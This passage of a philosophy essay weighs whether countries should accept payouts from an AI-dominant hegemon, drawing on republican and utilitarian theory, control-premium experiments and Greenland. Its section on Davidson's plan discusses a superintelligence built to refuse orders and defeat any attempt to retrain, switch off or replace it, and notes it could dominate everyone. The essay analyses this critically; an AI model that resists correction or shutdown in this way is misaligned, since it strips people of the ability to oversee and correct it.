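Much of the worry about payouts is that the hegemon will break its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in 1995 that it can lead two states to fight even when a peaceful deal would leave both better off, because a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its greater strength later. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause this problem, and people expect such shifts from advanced AI.

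In the running example, the country closes its AI programme in the first year and is supposed to receive 200 a year for decades. Once the programme is closed, the hegemon saves 200 a year by breaking the deal. The country can foresee this and may refuse to sign, even though a lasting deal would have left both sides better off. As a precedent, Wiaterek and Snoeij mention that poorer countries share genetic resources that scientists in richer countries use to make products such as pandemic medicines, but usually don't get the benefits in exchange.

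The temptation to break the deal needn't be overwhelming, since paying costs the hegemon only 2% of its income. A government that values its reputation might well keep paying. But republicans would still object to the hegemon's power to stop.

Suppose the treaty promises 200 a year to every country "in good standing", and the hegemon decides which countries are. Everyone knows that it will keep this promise, so there is no commitment problem. But the recipients have to worry about what the hegemon thinks of their data laws and votes at the UN. The hegemon can dominate them without breaking its promise, because the treaty lets it judge who qualifies.

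If the payments have no conditions, and the hegemon is certain to make them because its leaders are honest and always will be, the recipients no longer have any reason to flatter it for money. That is a great improvement, but a republican would still compare the recipients to the slaves of a kind master, since only the character of the hegemon's leaders keeps the payments safe. Many other people would say that nothing is left to complain about.

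A hegemon might also be certain to pay because it can't stop, for example if the 4,000 is already beyond its control. Then republicans should have no complaint about the payment itself, but the hegemon could still withdraw its AI models, as Washington did in June 2026, or stop selling chips, or win a war. With a secure 200 a year, the country could get through a long ban on the hegemon's software by buying worse substitutes, but it could not buy its way out of a blockade.

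## Does the objection hold if abuse is very unlikely, or impossible?

A hegemon that could win a war against any country it pays may not want to fight one. Its leaders may be decent, its voters may dislike foreign interventions, and it may have little to gain from bullying countries that already do most of what it asks. Republican theorists still object to its power. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, because power that nobody will use takes nothing away from anyone.

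### The gentle giant

The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant, born in an ordinary village, who is strong and clever enough to make everyone else do whatever she wants. She loathes the idea and moves to far-off hills to avoid the villagers, so the chance that she will ever interfere with them is effectively zero. On Pettit's account she still seems to dominate the whole village, which is strange because she keeps away from everyone in it. Kramer concludes, as *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) explains, that only the probable use of power makes people unfree.

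Ian Carter holds much the same view as Kramer, and Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson argued in 2007 that we are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. All four defend a more careful version of freedom as non-interference than the one the lucky slave seems to refute. Carter holds that you are either free or unfree to do something now, but that your freedom to do it next year is a matter of probability. On this view, a master who has never interfered might still do so, and that possibility already reduces the slave's overall freedom.

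Carter and Kramer also count combinations of options instead of single ones. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either, but not both. Kramer (2010) argues in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* that counting this way can explain everything republicans have noticed about domination. The shrewd slave can defy his master or stay out of trouble, but he can't do both. Similarly, a country that would lose 200 a year by passing a data law can pass the law or keep the money, but not both.

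So Carter and Kramer can also object to a payout that depends on good behaviour. They disagree with Pettit about a hegemon that would leave the country alone even after an open quarrel.

Probably no state is as reliable as the giant, because she is one person with a settled character, while a state changes its leaders. Suppose a payout lasts 40 years, the hegemon has a new government every four years, and each government has a 5% chance of abusing its power. The chance that all ten behave well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So although abuse is unlikely in any one term, there is about a 40% chance of it over the life of the deal, which should worry Carter and Kramer too. If the chance is 0.1% for each government, the chance of abuse over the 40 years is only about 1%. Carter and Kramer would then have little reason to worry, but Pettit still would.

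Boccacci wants to save the non-interference view, but thinks its defenders have to accept some awkward results. Suppose a slave's master gives her plenty of resources and hardly ever asks her to work. If he freed her, she would be destitute and other people would constantly interfere with her. She can do more as a slave, so by Carter and Kramer's measure she is freer as a slave.

A payout to a poor country could have the same effect. With 300 a year and a hegemon that rarely interferes, the country can do far more than it could with 100 and no hegemon. On the probability view, such a deal increases the country's freedom.

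Boccacci responds that domination can leave the amount of freedom unchanged, or even increase it, while making that freedom less valuable. One reason he gives for valuing freedom, taken from Carter, is that we are bad at predicting what we will want, so it is useful to keep options open that we don't care about today. A non-smoker might one day be glad to be free to smoke. Similarly, a country can't know which laws or allies it will want in 20 years, and options that depend on the hegemon's goodwill are a poor way to prepare for that. This gives people who reject Pettit's definition of freedom a reason to share some of his worry.

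### Two ways to be safe

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans ignore probability. No protection is perfect, they say, so protecting someone always means making it more probable that a powerful party won't interfere, whatever that party happens to want. The disagreement is easier to see if we split the chance of interference into two parts:

chance of interference = chance of wanting to interfere × chance of succeeding if one wants to

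Carter and Kramer care about the overall probability of interference, which is the chance that a power would want to interfere multiplied by the chance that it could if it wanted to. Pettit cares mainly about the second chance, which is high for a kind hegemon and low for a hostile neighbour whom other countries hold in check.

| | Chance it wants to interfere | Chance it succeeds if it wants to | Chance of interference |
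|---|---|---|---|
| Kind hegemon | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Hostile neighbour held in check | 50% | 2% | 1% |

If only the chance of interference matters, the country should be indifferent between the neighbour and the hegemon. On Pettit's account, it is nearly free of the neighbour but wholly at the mercy of the hegemon.

The country has practical reasons to prefer the hostile neighbour. It can reduce the 2% risk from the neighbour by finding another ally or strengthening its defences, but it can only reduce the 1% risk from the hegemon by staying in favour. Carter and Kramer can take this into account, because both courses of action change the probabilities and staying in favour also removes some of the country's options. But they have to deny that, when the risk is the same and will stay the same, it is worse to be safe because of someone's favour than because of one's own defences.

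It is hard to see how either side could prove its case on this last point. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) compares two sentences, "She will not interfere, but she could" and "She could interfere, but she will not". They describe the same facts, but the first makes the republican view sound right and the second makes it sound fussy. This matters little for the payout, though, because nobody can know that a government's chance of becoming abusive will stay at 1% for decades, and a country that signs away its AI programme will have trouble getting it back if the estimate was wrong.

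### A general with missiles

In 2003 the philosopher Gerald Gaus described a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept some nuclear missiles during the 1990s because maintaining them was his hobby. He never meant to fire them, and the people he could have killed had never heard of him. Gaus grants that everyone was a bit less secure than they thought, but he finds it absurd to say that everyone was also less free, and that they all became freer when the general gave up his missiles.

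Lovett could answer that the general had no social relationship with his potential victims, who never had to take account of him. Bryan (2021) rejects this reply in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, arguing that the victims depended on the general whether or not they knew it, and would have had good reason to humour him if they had found out.

Bryan accepts that the general dominated them, and argues that this is useful to know. The general could keep his missiles because governments kept poor track of nuclear material and didn't enforce their laws. People in countries with good missile defences were less exposed than others. On this view, a remote threat is a sign of these weaknesses, and the remedy is better monitoring, enforceable international law and better protection for potential victims.

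Bryan says the same about markets. Paul Sagar objects that if power alone makes people unfree, then OPEC, the oil exporters' group, makes nearly everyone unfree, since it could raise prices sharply whenever it liked. Bryan replies that republicans should accept this and call for global rules on powerful sellers.

Countries that receive payments from a hegemon know about its power and deal with it every day, so it would dominate them even on Lovett's narrower test. But Bryan's defence of the theory is less reassuring here. Somebody stronger than the general could have taken away his missiles, and governments acting together could regulate oil exporters, but by definition nobody is stronger than a hegemon. We could correctly identify the domination and still have no way to end it, which makes Paley's complaint about standards that nobody can meet more serious.

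### Three masters

Simpson turns Paley's complaint into a proof that no one can be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to overpower the slave alone, but any two are. Suppose one master wants to attack and the other two are too kind to help him. The slave is clearly at the mercy of the kind masters, because if either changed his mind, two masters could overpower him. Now suppose all three are kind. Two of them would now have to change their minds, but the slave still does what he likes only because they let him, and he still has reason to try to please them.

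Simpson's real-life example is a young Dalit, a member of the castes that others in India long treated as untouchable, who draws water from a village well. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. If all the villagers have sincerely given up caste prejudice, he can fetch his water without fear. But only their change of heart protects him, which republicans say is not enough. If even a kind master dominates his slave, then the reformed villagers dominate the Dalit too. Kings and generals also live among people who could gang up on them, so by this reasoning nobody is free.

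Pettit could say that only a person or an organisation can dominate someone, and the villagers are neither. Simpson thinks this would ruin Pettit's account of democracy. Republicans rely on the people to stop a government that turns tyrannical. No citizen could do that alone and the people aren't an organisation, so republicans have to believe that unorganised people can hold a power together. Simpson thinks they can. If holidaymakers on a beach could form a chain and pull out a drowning swimmer, they have the power to save him before anyone has linked arms. But then, as Kolodny also objects, the people have the same sort of power over each citizen.

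Lovett and Pettit accept most of this, but they deny that every set of people has the power its members would have if they teamed up. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people who live nearby could attack her if they teamed up. Even if two of them both want to, they can't yet do it. Each has to know what the other wants and know that the other knows it, and they need a plan that is obvious to both, such as a time and place to meet. In a decent society it is dangerous to ask a neighbour to help you mug someone. Lovett and Pettit call people who already meet these conditions, like the racists in Pettit's café, a capable team.

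In a healthy democracy, they argue, the people are a capable team against a government that attacks the constitution, because protesters can expect others to join them. They aren't a capable team against a randomly chosen citizen, because anyone who proposed persecuting her would probably meet with disgust, and the norms that help people resist the government would make that reaction more likely.

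The reply works well for the jogger but less well for the three masters, who know each other and could easily come to an agreement. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to defer to the masters, but they say he isn't dominated yet and is responding to the probability that they will gain the power to hurt him. From the slave's position, this distinction seems thin. It also means republicans have to rely on probabilities in exactly the cases where people could easily team up.

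### A world without a hegemon

States are more like the three masters than like strangers in a park. There are fewer than 200 of them, and they have embassies and spies to find out what the others want. Many already make military plans together, and two allied countries with a joint command are a capable team.

Suppose a small country can defend itself against a force of up to 5 units, and each of its three neighbours has 3. No neighbour can conquer it alone, but any two can, because together they have 6. If two of the neighbours have a working alliance, they dominate the small country now. If all three distrust each other, nobody dominates it yet, though it has reason to watch them.

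Many real countries are worse off than this because a neighbour could defeat them without help. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, they are dominated already, as Wood accepts. A critic can then ask what an AI hegemon would add to their domination.

A dominant AI power would be one that nobody outside it could check. Today a strong country that attacks a weak one risks other powers arming the victim, imposing sanctions or joining the war. These checks often fail, but they still make attacks riskier. A hegemon with a force of 100 in the example above needs no partner and can ignore objections from all three neighbours.

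The hegemon might also improve matters. If it forbids the three neighbours to attack, the small country no longer has to worry about any pair of them. It depends on one distant government instead of several nearby ones that may want its land. A country that has feared its neighbour for generations could reasonably prefer this, and republicans who want to reduce domination overall would have to weigh it. The objection to hegemony is therefore weakest for countries that now have a dangerous neighbour and no reliable friends, and strongest for countries like those in Pettit's approximation, which have enough allies and trading partners to be fairly secure today.

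Simpson instead concludes that, since no institution can stop every group that might gang up on us, freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's self-restraint, which he calls civic virtue. If he is right, a country could be free under a hegemon whose self-restraint was firm enough. We would then be back to estimating how likely the hegemon's governments are to behave well. Civic virtue also seems easier to count on among citizens who share laws and have to go on living together than between a hegemon's voters and people abroad they will never meet.

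### A superintelligence that is certain to be kind

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. People who work on friendly AI could answer that they are aiming for more than luck. They are trying to design a superintelligence that would never want to act against humanity's interests or change its motives. If they succeeded, abuse would never happen.

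Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks we would be unfree, because the machine could still harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence and isn't sure that a machine with such limits would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its permanent idea of our interests might differ from ours.

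Pettit has allowed that an obstacle in a powerful party's own mind can end its domination, if the obstacle makes it unable to interfere. Simpson cites Pettit's example of a phobia. A man who is terrified of heights can't chase you up a ladder, even if he wants to, so you don't depend on his good nature. A man who merely disapproves of chasing people could change his mind. Sparrow asks whether a friendly AI would be more like the first man or the second.

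Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps. In a slightly shortened form, with letters to keep them apart from the steps of the argument about payouts, they are:

- A. We should want to be free.
- B. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
- C. If we should not want anything to dominate us, we should not want there to be anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
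- D. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
- E. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Someone who trusts the machine's designers will probably reject D, arguing that a machine which always serves our interests doesn't interfere arbitrarily. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Even if the machine asked us what we wanted and listened, we couldn't overthrow it if we disagreed, and he thinks the ability to overthrow a government is the ultimate check on its power. Carter and Kramer would reject B, because they don't think a power nobody will use takes away any freedom.

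Luck rejects A. He starts by replacing the friendly superintelligence with God, whom he takes to be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good. Sparrow's reasons for D then apply to God too. God's goodness doesn't give us control over what God does, we couldn't overthrow God, and we couldn't look God in the eye as an equal. So people who accept Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects many of them to find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would be pleased to be wrong.

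Luck then argues that we shouldn't want to be completely free. In one of his stories, technology corrupts humanity, which decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. If humanity's superintelligence can't act against human wishes, it has to let this happen. If it can, it stops the attack, and that future is clearly better even though the machine dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it should.

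Luck adds that we already accept something like this in families. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that removing parents' power altogether would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more. Luck grants that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are, and he uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable.

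For readers who would be content, or relieved, if there were no God, the comparison with God is no reason to reject Sparrow's argument. The story about the aliens is more persuasive, but republicans already agree that someone should be able to stop people from doing terrible things, which is why they want laws and police. They also want the people who live under that power to be able to control it. Luck tells us that the machine in his story is right, but the people in the story don't know that, and they couldn't have stopped it if it had been wrong.

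Luck also accepts that we would be less free under a kind superintelligence, and only denies that this has to be bad. If we apply his view to the payout, he would accept step 3 of the argument, that the recipients don't regain their freedom, but dispute step 4, that the payout can't make up for this. Even Sparrow says that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to be an AI's pets, though the benefits would have to be spectacular.

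### When the ruler is a state

Sparrow and Luck write about an AI that rules, but an AI hegemon is a group of people who rule with the help of AI. This difference changes the argument in several ways.

Step D is less certain for a state, because courts and voters may restrain its officials, although they do less to protect people abroad. AI could also weaken the checks on a state. A government that wants to attack another country has always needed willing soldiers, engineers and clerks, and some of them may refuse. If machines do their jobs, fewer people can refuse, and a state with very capable AI becomes more like Sparrow's superintelligence.

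Luck's reply to Sparrow is much weaker as a defence of a state, because it relies on an agent that knows what is right and acts on it. Luck isn't confident that even a superintelligence would do this, and no government comes close. Governments make mistakes and have interests of their own, often at odds with those of the countries they pay. If a hegemon told its recipients they were "optimally free", they would have to trust its claim.

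A state also can't give the kind of guarantee that designers of friendly AI have in mind. Its leaders can sincerely promise never to attack, but they can't control the next government's motives. A constitution can forbid an attack, but a government with a strong enough army may ignore it. To make abuse impossible, or nearly so, the hegemon would have to put the power to attack beyond the reach of its own leaders.

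### An AI that refuses

Tom Davidson's plan for Forethought tries to do this with AI. He wants the middle powers to press the United States to design superintelligence that refuses to help crush other countries. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else, but its AI would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Their citizens could live without American interference and be very rich by today's standards.

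Davidson thinks the United States might agree. He argues that seizing control of other countries isn't one of its important goals, and that in return those countries would cooperate economically, leave its data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war.

If the plan worked, a president who wanted to punish a small country could no longer do so at will, because the systems needed to carry out the order would refuse. This would make the hegemon's power less arbitrary in a way that a promise can't, since the plan lowers the chance that an attempt would succeed and a promise at best makes a president less likely to want to try. Lovett could count that as a gain in freedom. Pettit would still want the other countries to have a say in where to draw the line between persuasion and interference.

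How much this protects a country that lives on payouts depends on what the AI refuses to do. An AI that only refuses to fight wouldn't stop the hegemon from cancelling the payments or withholding its models. Davidson suggests a broader version, in which the AI would also ensure that other countries kept equal access to frontier AI. The AI could protect the payments too, but each added protection would take another decision away from the hegemon's voters.

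Davidson acknowledges that for the plan to truly bind the United States, the country would have to be unable to attack the middle powers no matter how hard it tried. Its government would have to remain bound even if it tried to retrain the AI, switch it off, train a stronger one, pass new laws or send the army to destroy the data centres where the AI runs. This means permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which Americans might think insane.

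Other countries would also find this safeguard very hard to check. Even if inspectors examined how the company trained the AI and found that it refused as promised in every test, they would still have to establish that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Davidson compares this to working out who would win a civil war, which is a different kind of question from whether a machine has some technical property. The evidence would also get harder to collect as the hegemon pulled ahead.

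He expects that in practice the United States would hand control to such an AI gradually, with no clear moment when this became irreversible. The middle powers could start now by asking to see the rules that govern AI systems in the US government and arguing that powerful military AI should obey international law.

Carter and Kramer could welcome a partial version of this plan. If it cut the chance of an attack from 5% to 1%, other countries would be freer by Carter and Kramer's measure, even if a determined government could undo it within a year. On Pettit's account, a government that can remove the safeguard whenever it likes still has the power to attack. But if removing it takes a year and everyone would notice, other countries have time to react, as long as they are still strong enough for their reaction to matter.

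The plan has a deeper problem if it succeeds completely. An AI that can defeat every attempt by the world's strongest state to change it or switch it off could presumably defeat everyone else too. The small countries would no longer be at the mercy of the hegemon's leaders, but they and the hegemon's citizens would live under a machine that none of them could remove. Sparrow's argument would then apply almost unchanged. It would fail only if the AI were unable to turn against them, not just unwilling.

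The AI would also have to judge whether a trade embargo, a loan with strict conditions, or an advertising campaign before an election counts as an attack on a country's sovereignty. Whoever decides this has some power over both sides. If the AI's decisions are final, a mistake in how its designers described sovereignty could last as long as the AI does. If some government can correct the AI, that government can also remove the refusal.

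Several countries could instead share the right to correct the AI. Simpson gives the example of a nuclear missile that three officials can launch only by turning their keys at the same moment, so that none of them has the power alone. If the hegemon and several of the countries it pays each held a key to the AI, no government could change it without the others. The key-holders could still agree to use it against a country that had no key. The hegemon would also have to accept the arrangement while it still needed something from the other countries, since later it would have little reason to.

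## Would a utilitarian take the payment?

A government that holds out for a shared key to the hegemon's AI gives up 200 a year while it waits. Utilitarians judge that wait by its effect on people's lives, and many would tell the government to take the payment.

### The case for signing

Like Lind, Bentham and Paley in the eighteenth century, utilitarians value freedom mainly for its effects. They think living at someone's mercy is bad because it makes people afraid, disrupts their plans and sometimes leads to harm. If the payout still leaves people better off, a utilitarian sees no further loss to make up for and would reject step 4 of the republican argument as false.

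The case for taking the payment is strongest for poor countries. A payout of 200 would multiply the income of a country with 10, a tenth of the income in the running example, by 21. Some of the money would buy vaccines, clean water and trained midwives, which would save lives. If ministers refused the payout on principle, their own children would seldom be the ones who went without vaccines. The forecast in *The Lancet* of deaths from the American aid cuts shows how much even fairly small transfers can matter.

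Republicans can cite the same forecast, because those deaths would follow from a payer changing its mind. But a utilitarian can reply that this is a reason to want lasting aid, not to have gone without aid. If a vaccine programme kept people alive for 20 years, they had those years even if the programme later closed.

### How much risk is worth taking?

Utilitarians can estimate how likely abuse would have to be before a country should refuse. As in the exit-cost calculation, let well-being rise with the logarithm of income, so that doubling a poor country's income does its people as much good as doubling a rich one's. A country that refuses the payout has 100. A country that signs has 300 if the hegemon behaves well and 40 if it abuses its power, which is what a cut-off left after ten years. If p is the chance of abuse, signing is better on average when

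(1 − p) ln 300 + p ln 40 > ln 100

and solving for p gives

p < ln(300/100) / ln(300/40) = 1.10 / 2.01 ≈ 0.55.

So a utilitarian would take the payment unless the chance of abuse were above about 55%. On this view, a government that saw a 50% chance of abuse should still accept.

But a hegemon can do much worse than stop paying. Suppose abuse means conquest or famine, modeled as leaving the country with an income of 1, a hundredth of its old income. The threshold becomes 1.10 / 5.70, or about 19%.

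The logarithm is only one guess about how money affects well-being. If every extra unit of income did the same amount of good, the country could accept a much higher risk. Some people think low incomes are far worse than the logarithm implies. One formula for their view is −1/income, under which doubling an income of 1 does more good than raising an income of 2 to any amount, however large.

| How well-being depends on income | Sign if abuse leaves 40 and its chance is below | Sign if abuse leaves 1 and its chance is below |
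|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts the same | 77% | 67% |
| Logarithm of income | 55% | 19% |
| −1/income | 31% | 0.7% |

Two utilitarians could therefore agree about the hegemon's character and still give opposite advice because they disagree about how bad the worst outcome is. One might sign at a 50% risk, while the other might refuse at 1%. Anyone who says the payout is obviously worth it, or obviously isn't, has probably already assumed a particular meaning of "abuse".

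The calculation also treats refusal as safe, but a hegemon can withdraw its models from a country that never signed, undersell its factories or invade it. Let q be the chance of abuse after a refusal, and p₀ the threshold from the table. If abuse would leave the country with the same income whether or not it signed, it should sign as long as p is below q + (1 − q)p₀. With q at 20%, the logarithmic thresholds rise from 55% to 64% and from 19% to 35%. If signing doesn't raise the risk, the country should always sign, since it would have three times the money at the same risk.

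The answer therefore depends on how much protection the country gives up with its AI programme. A utilitarian would sell a programme too weak to ever hold the hegemon back. But suppose that keeping a strong programme would cut the chance of abuse from 30% to 5%. The country should still sign if abuse would leave it with 40, since the 30% risk is below the 57% threshold for that case, but not if abuse would leave it with 1, where the threshold is 23%.

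### Deals that last for decades

As with the ten successive governments, small risks add up over a long deal. If the chance of abuse is 1% a year, the chance of it happening within 50 years is about 40%. That is below the 55% threshold and well above the 19% one.

This comparison slightly undervalues the payout, because abuse that starts in year 40 comes after 39 good years. Counting the years spent under abuse is fairer. If abuse never ends once it has begun, the country spends on average about 22% of the 50 years under it. The payout is then still clearly worth taking if abuse leaves 40, but narrowly not worth taking if abuse leaves 1. Over 200 years, the country would spend about 57% of the time under abuse, and the payout would not be worth taking even if abuse leaves 40.

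These results depend on abuse being permanent. Suppose instead that once abuse begins, there is a 10% chance each year that it ends and the payments resume. In the long run, the country would spend about 9% of its time under abuse, which is below both thresholds. A utilitarian should therefore care at least as much about whether a country can escape abuse as about how likely abuse is to begin.

Countries have recovered from bad periods partly because another country was strong enough to help, by arming a resistance, taking in refugees, or being visibly better run. A hegemon has no rival strong enough to do this. Davidson's essay for Forethought lists this first among the impartial reasons for keeping middle powers strong. If the United States dominated the world and its political system then failed, the failure would be global.

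If ten countries each have an independent 10% chance of falling under a tyrant, on average one falls. If all ten are instead under a hegemon that has a 10% chance of becoming tyrannical, the average is still one, because there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten fall. A utilitarian who only adds up the victims would see no difference between the two worlds. But in the first world a fallen country usually has free neighbours that might help it recover, and in the second it has none.

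Davidson also points out that separate countries can try different laws and political systems, which seems useful when nobody knows how to govern a world with superintelligence. A country that lives on payouts could still experiment, but perhaps not with anything the hegemon dislikes. He expects middle powers to push the leader to remain a free-market democracy, since they would want several American companies competing for their business and would trust a democratic ally more.

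The drawbacks he lists matter just as much to a utilitarian. Several strong powers are more likely to fight wars than one. They may race to build dangerous technology, or hand decisions to AI systems whose goals differ from ours, because each fears falling behind. Stopping someone from making a biological weapon is also harder when many governments have to cooperate. If a payout ended a race that had a serious chance of killing everyone, a utilitarian could accept a great deal of dependence in exchange. The risk q of refusing would then include the risk of the race.

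Davidson gives no weights, and it is hard to see where anyone would get them. But the two lists support different kinds of deal. The dangers of racing are a reason to limit what every country, including the leader, builds, while the danger of a single point of failure is a reason not to let one country control those limits.

### Fear without abuse

Dependence can make people worse off even if the hegemon never does anything. If a minister drops a law because the hegemon might dislike it, the country loses that law, but a count of abuses would miss the loss because nobody interfered.

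Václav Havel described a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who put pro-regime slogans in his shop window. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, the grocer signalled his cooperation and also extended the regime's reach. Passers-by had one more reason to think that everyone else was going along. When a newspaper in a recipient country stops criticising the hegemon, it has a similar effect on other newspapers, even if its editor is only being careful.

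Self-censorship harms well-being because people dislike having to do it and because it hides mistakes. If doctors in a recipient country notice that the hegemon's cheap medicine has a dangerous side effect but keep quiet for fear of losing the payments, more patients will take the medicine. Self-censorship is also a reason to expect abuse to last longer.

A utilitarian can include the fear in the calculation. Suppose that living under the hegemon's power feels as bad to people as losing 20% of their income. Then 300 a year is worth only 240 to them, and the thresholds fall from 55% to 49% and from 19% to 16%. The answer would change only for countries already close to a threshold. If the hegemon never abused its power, the fear would have to feel as bad as losing two-thirds of one's income to make the payout a bad deal. A slave's fear is surely that bad, but the unease of a citizen in a rich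 country with a powerful patron probably isn't.

### Pettit counts too

In his 1997 book, Pettit treats non-domination as a goal to promote and not as a constraint, so he can't object in principle to putting freedom into a sum, though other republicans may. Someone who treats honesty as a goal will tell one lie to prevent five, which someone who treats it as a constraint will refuse to do. On Pettit's view, a state may therefore accept some domination if doing so reduces domination overall.

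Like Lovett, a utilitarian would count the people whom the payout frees from bosses and landlords, so by taking it he wouldn't necessarily be trading freedom for comfort. He would also count better food, longer lives and holidays, which are most of what a comfortable country would buy with the 200.

Pettit also recommended non-domination partly because it benefits people. They live with less uncertainty, don't have to keep placating the powerful, and can see themselves as other people's equals. Utilitarians care about all of these benefits. They disagree with Pettit about a hegemon that is certain to be kind, because people living under it would have nothing to be uncertain about and nobody to placate.

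### What people give up to stay in control

If people care about being in control, a utilitarian has to count that, and economists have tried to measure how much they care. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people choose whether winning \$20 would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's answer to a different one. Before choosing, they saw the questions briefly and estimated how likely each was to be answered correctly. Someone who only wanted money and trusted their own estimates would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 64.9% of the time, and on average were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

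Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the comparison uses each person's own estimates, which already include any overconfidence. The average hides big differences between people. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported that the most common premium was zero, that more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and that some people preferred not to be in control. Giving participants more information about the partner made little difference. A separate group that chose without first writing down any probabilities bet on themselves more often, so seeing the cost in numbers may have held the others back.

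Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a workplace game in which a principal could run a project himself or let an agent run it. The principal named the least effort from the agent at which he would hand over the decision. At that level of effort, he treated two gambles as equally good, one with control and one without. Later he put a cash value on the same two gambles when neither involved any control. If he now valued the gamble that had come without control more highly, he must have been willing to give up money for control in the first part. A large majority of participants valued control for its own sake in this way.

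Neither experiment shows what people like about control. They might enjoy choosing, enjoy having power over others, or dislike having someone else choose for them. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, tried to separate these motives with 244 students in Cologne. In a typical round, a player won 75 or 25 points depending on which of two cards was picked. Players could bid for the right to pick, and a player who won it would see which card was worth 75 and take it. Otherwise the other player picked without knowing which card was better for the bidder, so the bidder's chances were even. The right to pick was therefore worth 25 points to someone who didn't mind risk. After allowing for each person's dislike of risk, measured with separate lottery questions, Neri and Rommeswinkel found that players overbid by about 20% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes, or about 10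 points in this round.

In another version of the game, the winning bidder received the good card without making a choice. Players overbid about as much as before, so they were apparently not paying for the pleasure of choosing. They also bid no more when winning gave them additional power over the other player's earnings. A dislike of having others determine their results best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of players.

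*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) casts doubt on whether this helps republicans, who also object to being exposed to other people's choices. It describes experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control, but the only significant motive was self-reliance. Independence from others and power over them made no significant difference. If that is right, the experiments support a country's wish to do things for itself, which republicans such as Pettit and Skinner carefully distinguish from freedom. A self-reliant country might dislike buying AI services from ten competing suppliers almost as much as taking a payout from a hegemon.

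Neri and Rommeswinkel also report Bartling and colleagues' finding that principals valued control more when their interests were closer to the agent's. This is a problem for a friendly hegemon, because it shows that fear of a bad decision can't be the whole reason people want control. If it were, principals would have valued control less as the agent became a safer choice. Participants also valued control more when more money was at stake.

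### From a quiz to a country

A country that refuses the payout has 100 instead of 300, so it gives up two-thirds of the income it could have had. That is more than four times the largest premium in the quiz experiment and more than three times the 20% in the card game. If a country valued control as much as the participants did, and would give up 15% of its income for it, it would prefer 100 with control to anything up to 118 without it. If it would give up 20%, the figure is 125. It would therefore refuse a payout of 18 a year in the first case and 25 in the second, but it would accept 200 in either.

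The experiments are poor guides here in some ways. They last about an hour and a half and involve a few dollars. The partner in the quiz doesn't know that anyone has bet on him, and can't use his position to demand anything later. Participants paid to avoid relying on somebody for a single payment, which is very different from living for decades under a power that can cut off your hospitals' software. If control matters more as the stakes rise, as Bartling and colleagues found, the true premium could be much larger.

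It could also be smaller, because a person who bets on her own quiz answer controls that answer, while a citizen of an independent country of 10 million people has one vote among millions on AI policy. Most citizens never think about AI policy. National independence may matter to them for other reasons, such as pride or trust in their own government, but the experiments don't measure those.

### Greenland

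Greenland is a useful test because its people have had to think about independence, money and a much stronger country together. It is a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 57,000 people. Denmark pays it roughly \$800 million a year, about half of the Greenlandic government's revenue, according to GZERO Media. That is around \$14,000 a person. Greenlanders elect two members of the Danish parliament, which gives them a little influence over the payer.

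Most Greenlanders want independence eventually. A University of Copenhagen survey published in 2019, cited by the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, found that 67.7% did. Verian's *Opinion poll in Greenland, January 2025* (2025), based on 497 interviews, found that 56% would vote for independence in a referendum that day and 28% would vote against it. When the question mentioned a lower standard of living, 45% did not want independence. The two questions were worded differently, but the difference suggests that about one Greenlander in six would turn against independence if it lowered the standard of living. A small majority thought Denmark should keep supporting Greenland financially after independence. They want the money without the dependence, which is what the secure fund of 4,000 was meant to provide.

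In the same poll, 6% of people wanted to leave Denmark and join the United States, and 85% did not. A year later, in January 2026, American officials were discussing lump sums of \$10,000 to \$100,000 for each Greenlander to persuade them to leave Denmark and possibly join the United States, according to RTÉ's *Trump administration mulls payments to sway Greenlanders to join US*. Paying everyone the larger sum would have cost almost \$6 billion. Another idea was a compact of free association, like those the United States has with Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau. Under these compacts, the United States provides services and protection, and its armed forces operate freely there. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, had already said "Enough is enough" in response to the president's latest demand for the island.

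The poll didn't offer anyone money, so the 85% doesn't prove that people won't sell their country. Officials later discussed payments, but if leaving Denmark meant losing the Danish grant, \$100,000 would replace it for only about seven years and \$10,000 for less than nine months. It's unclear from the reports whether the United States would have paid for anything else. A Greenlander who cared only about money might therefore have refused too, so we can't tell from the refusal how much the others valued their independence.

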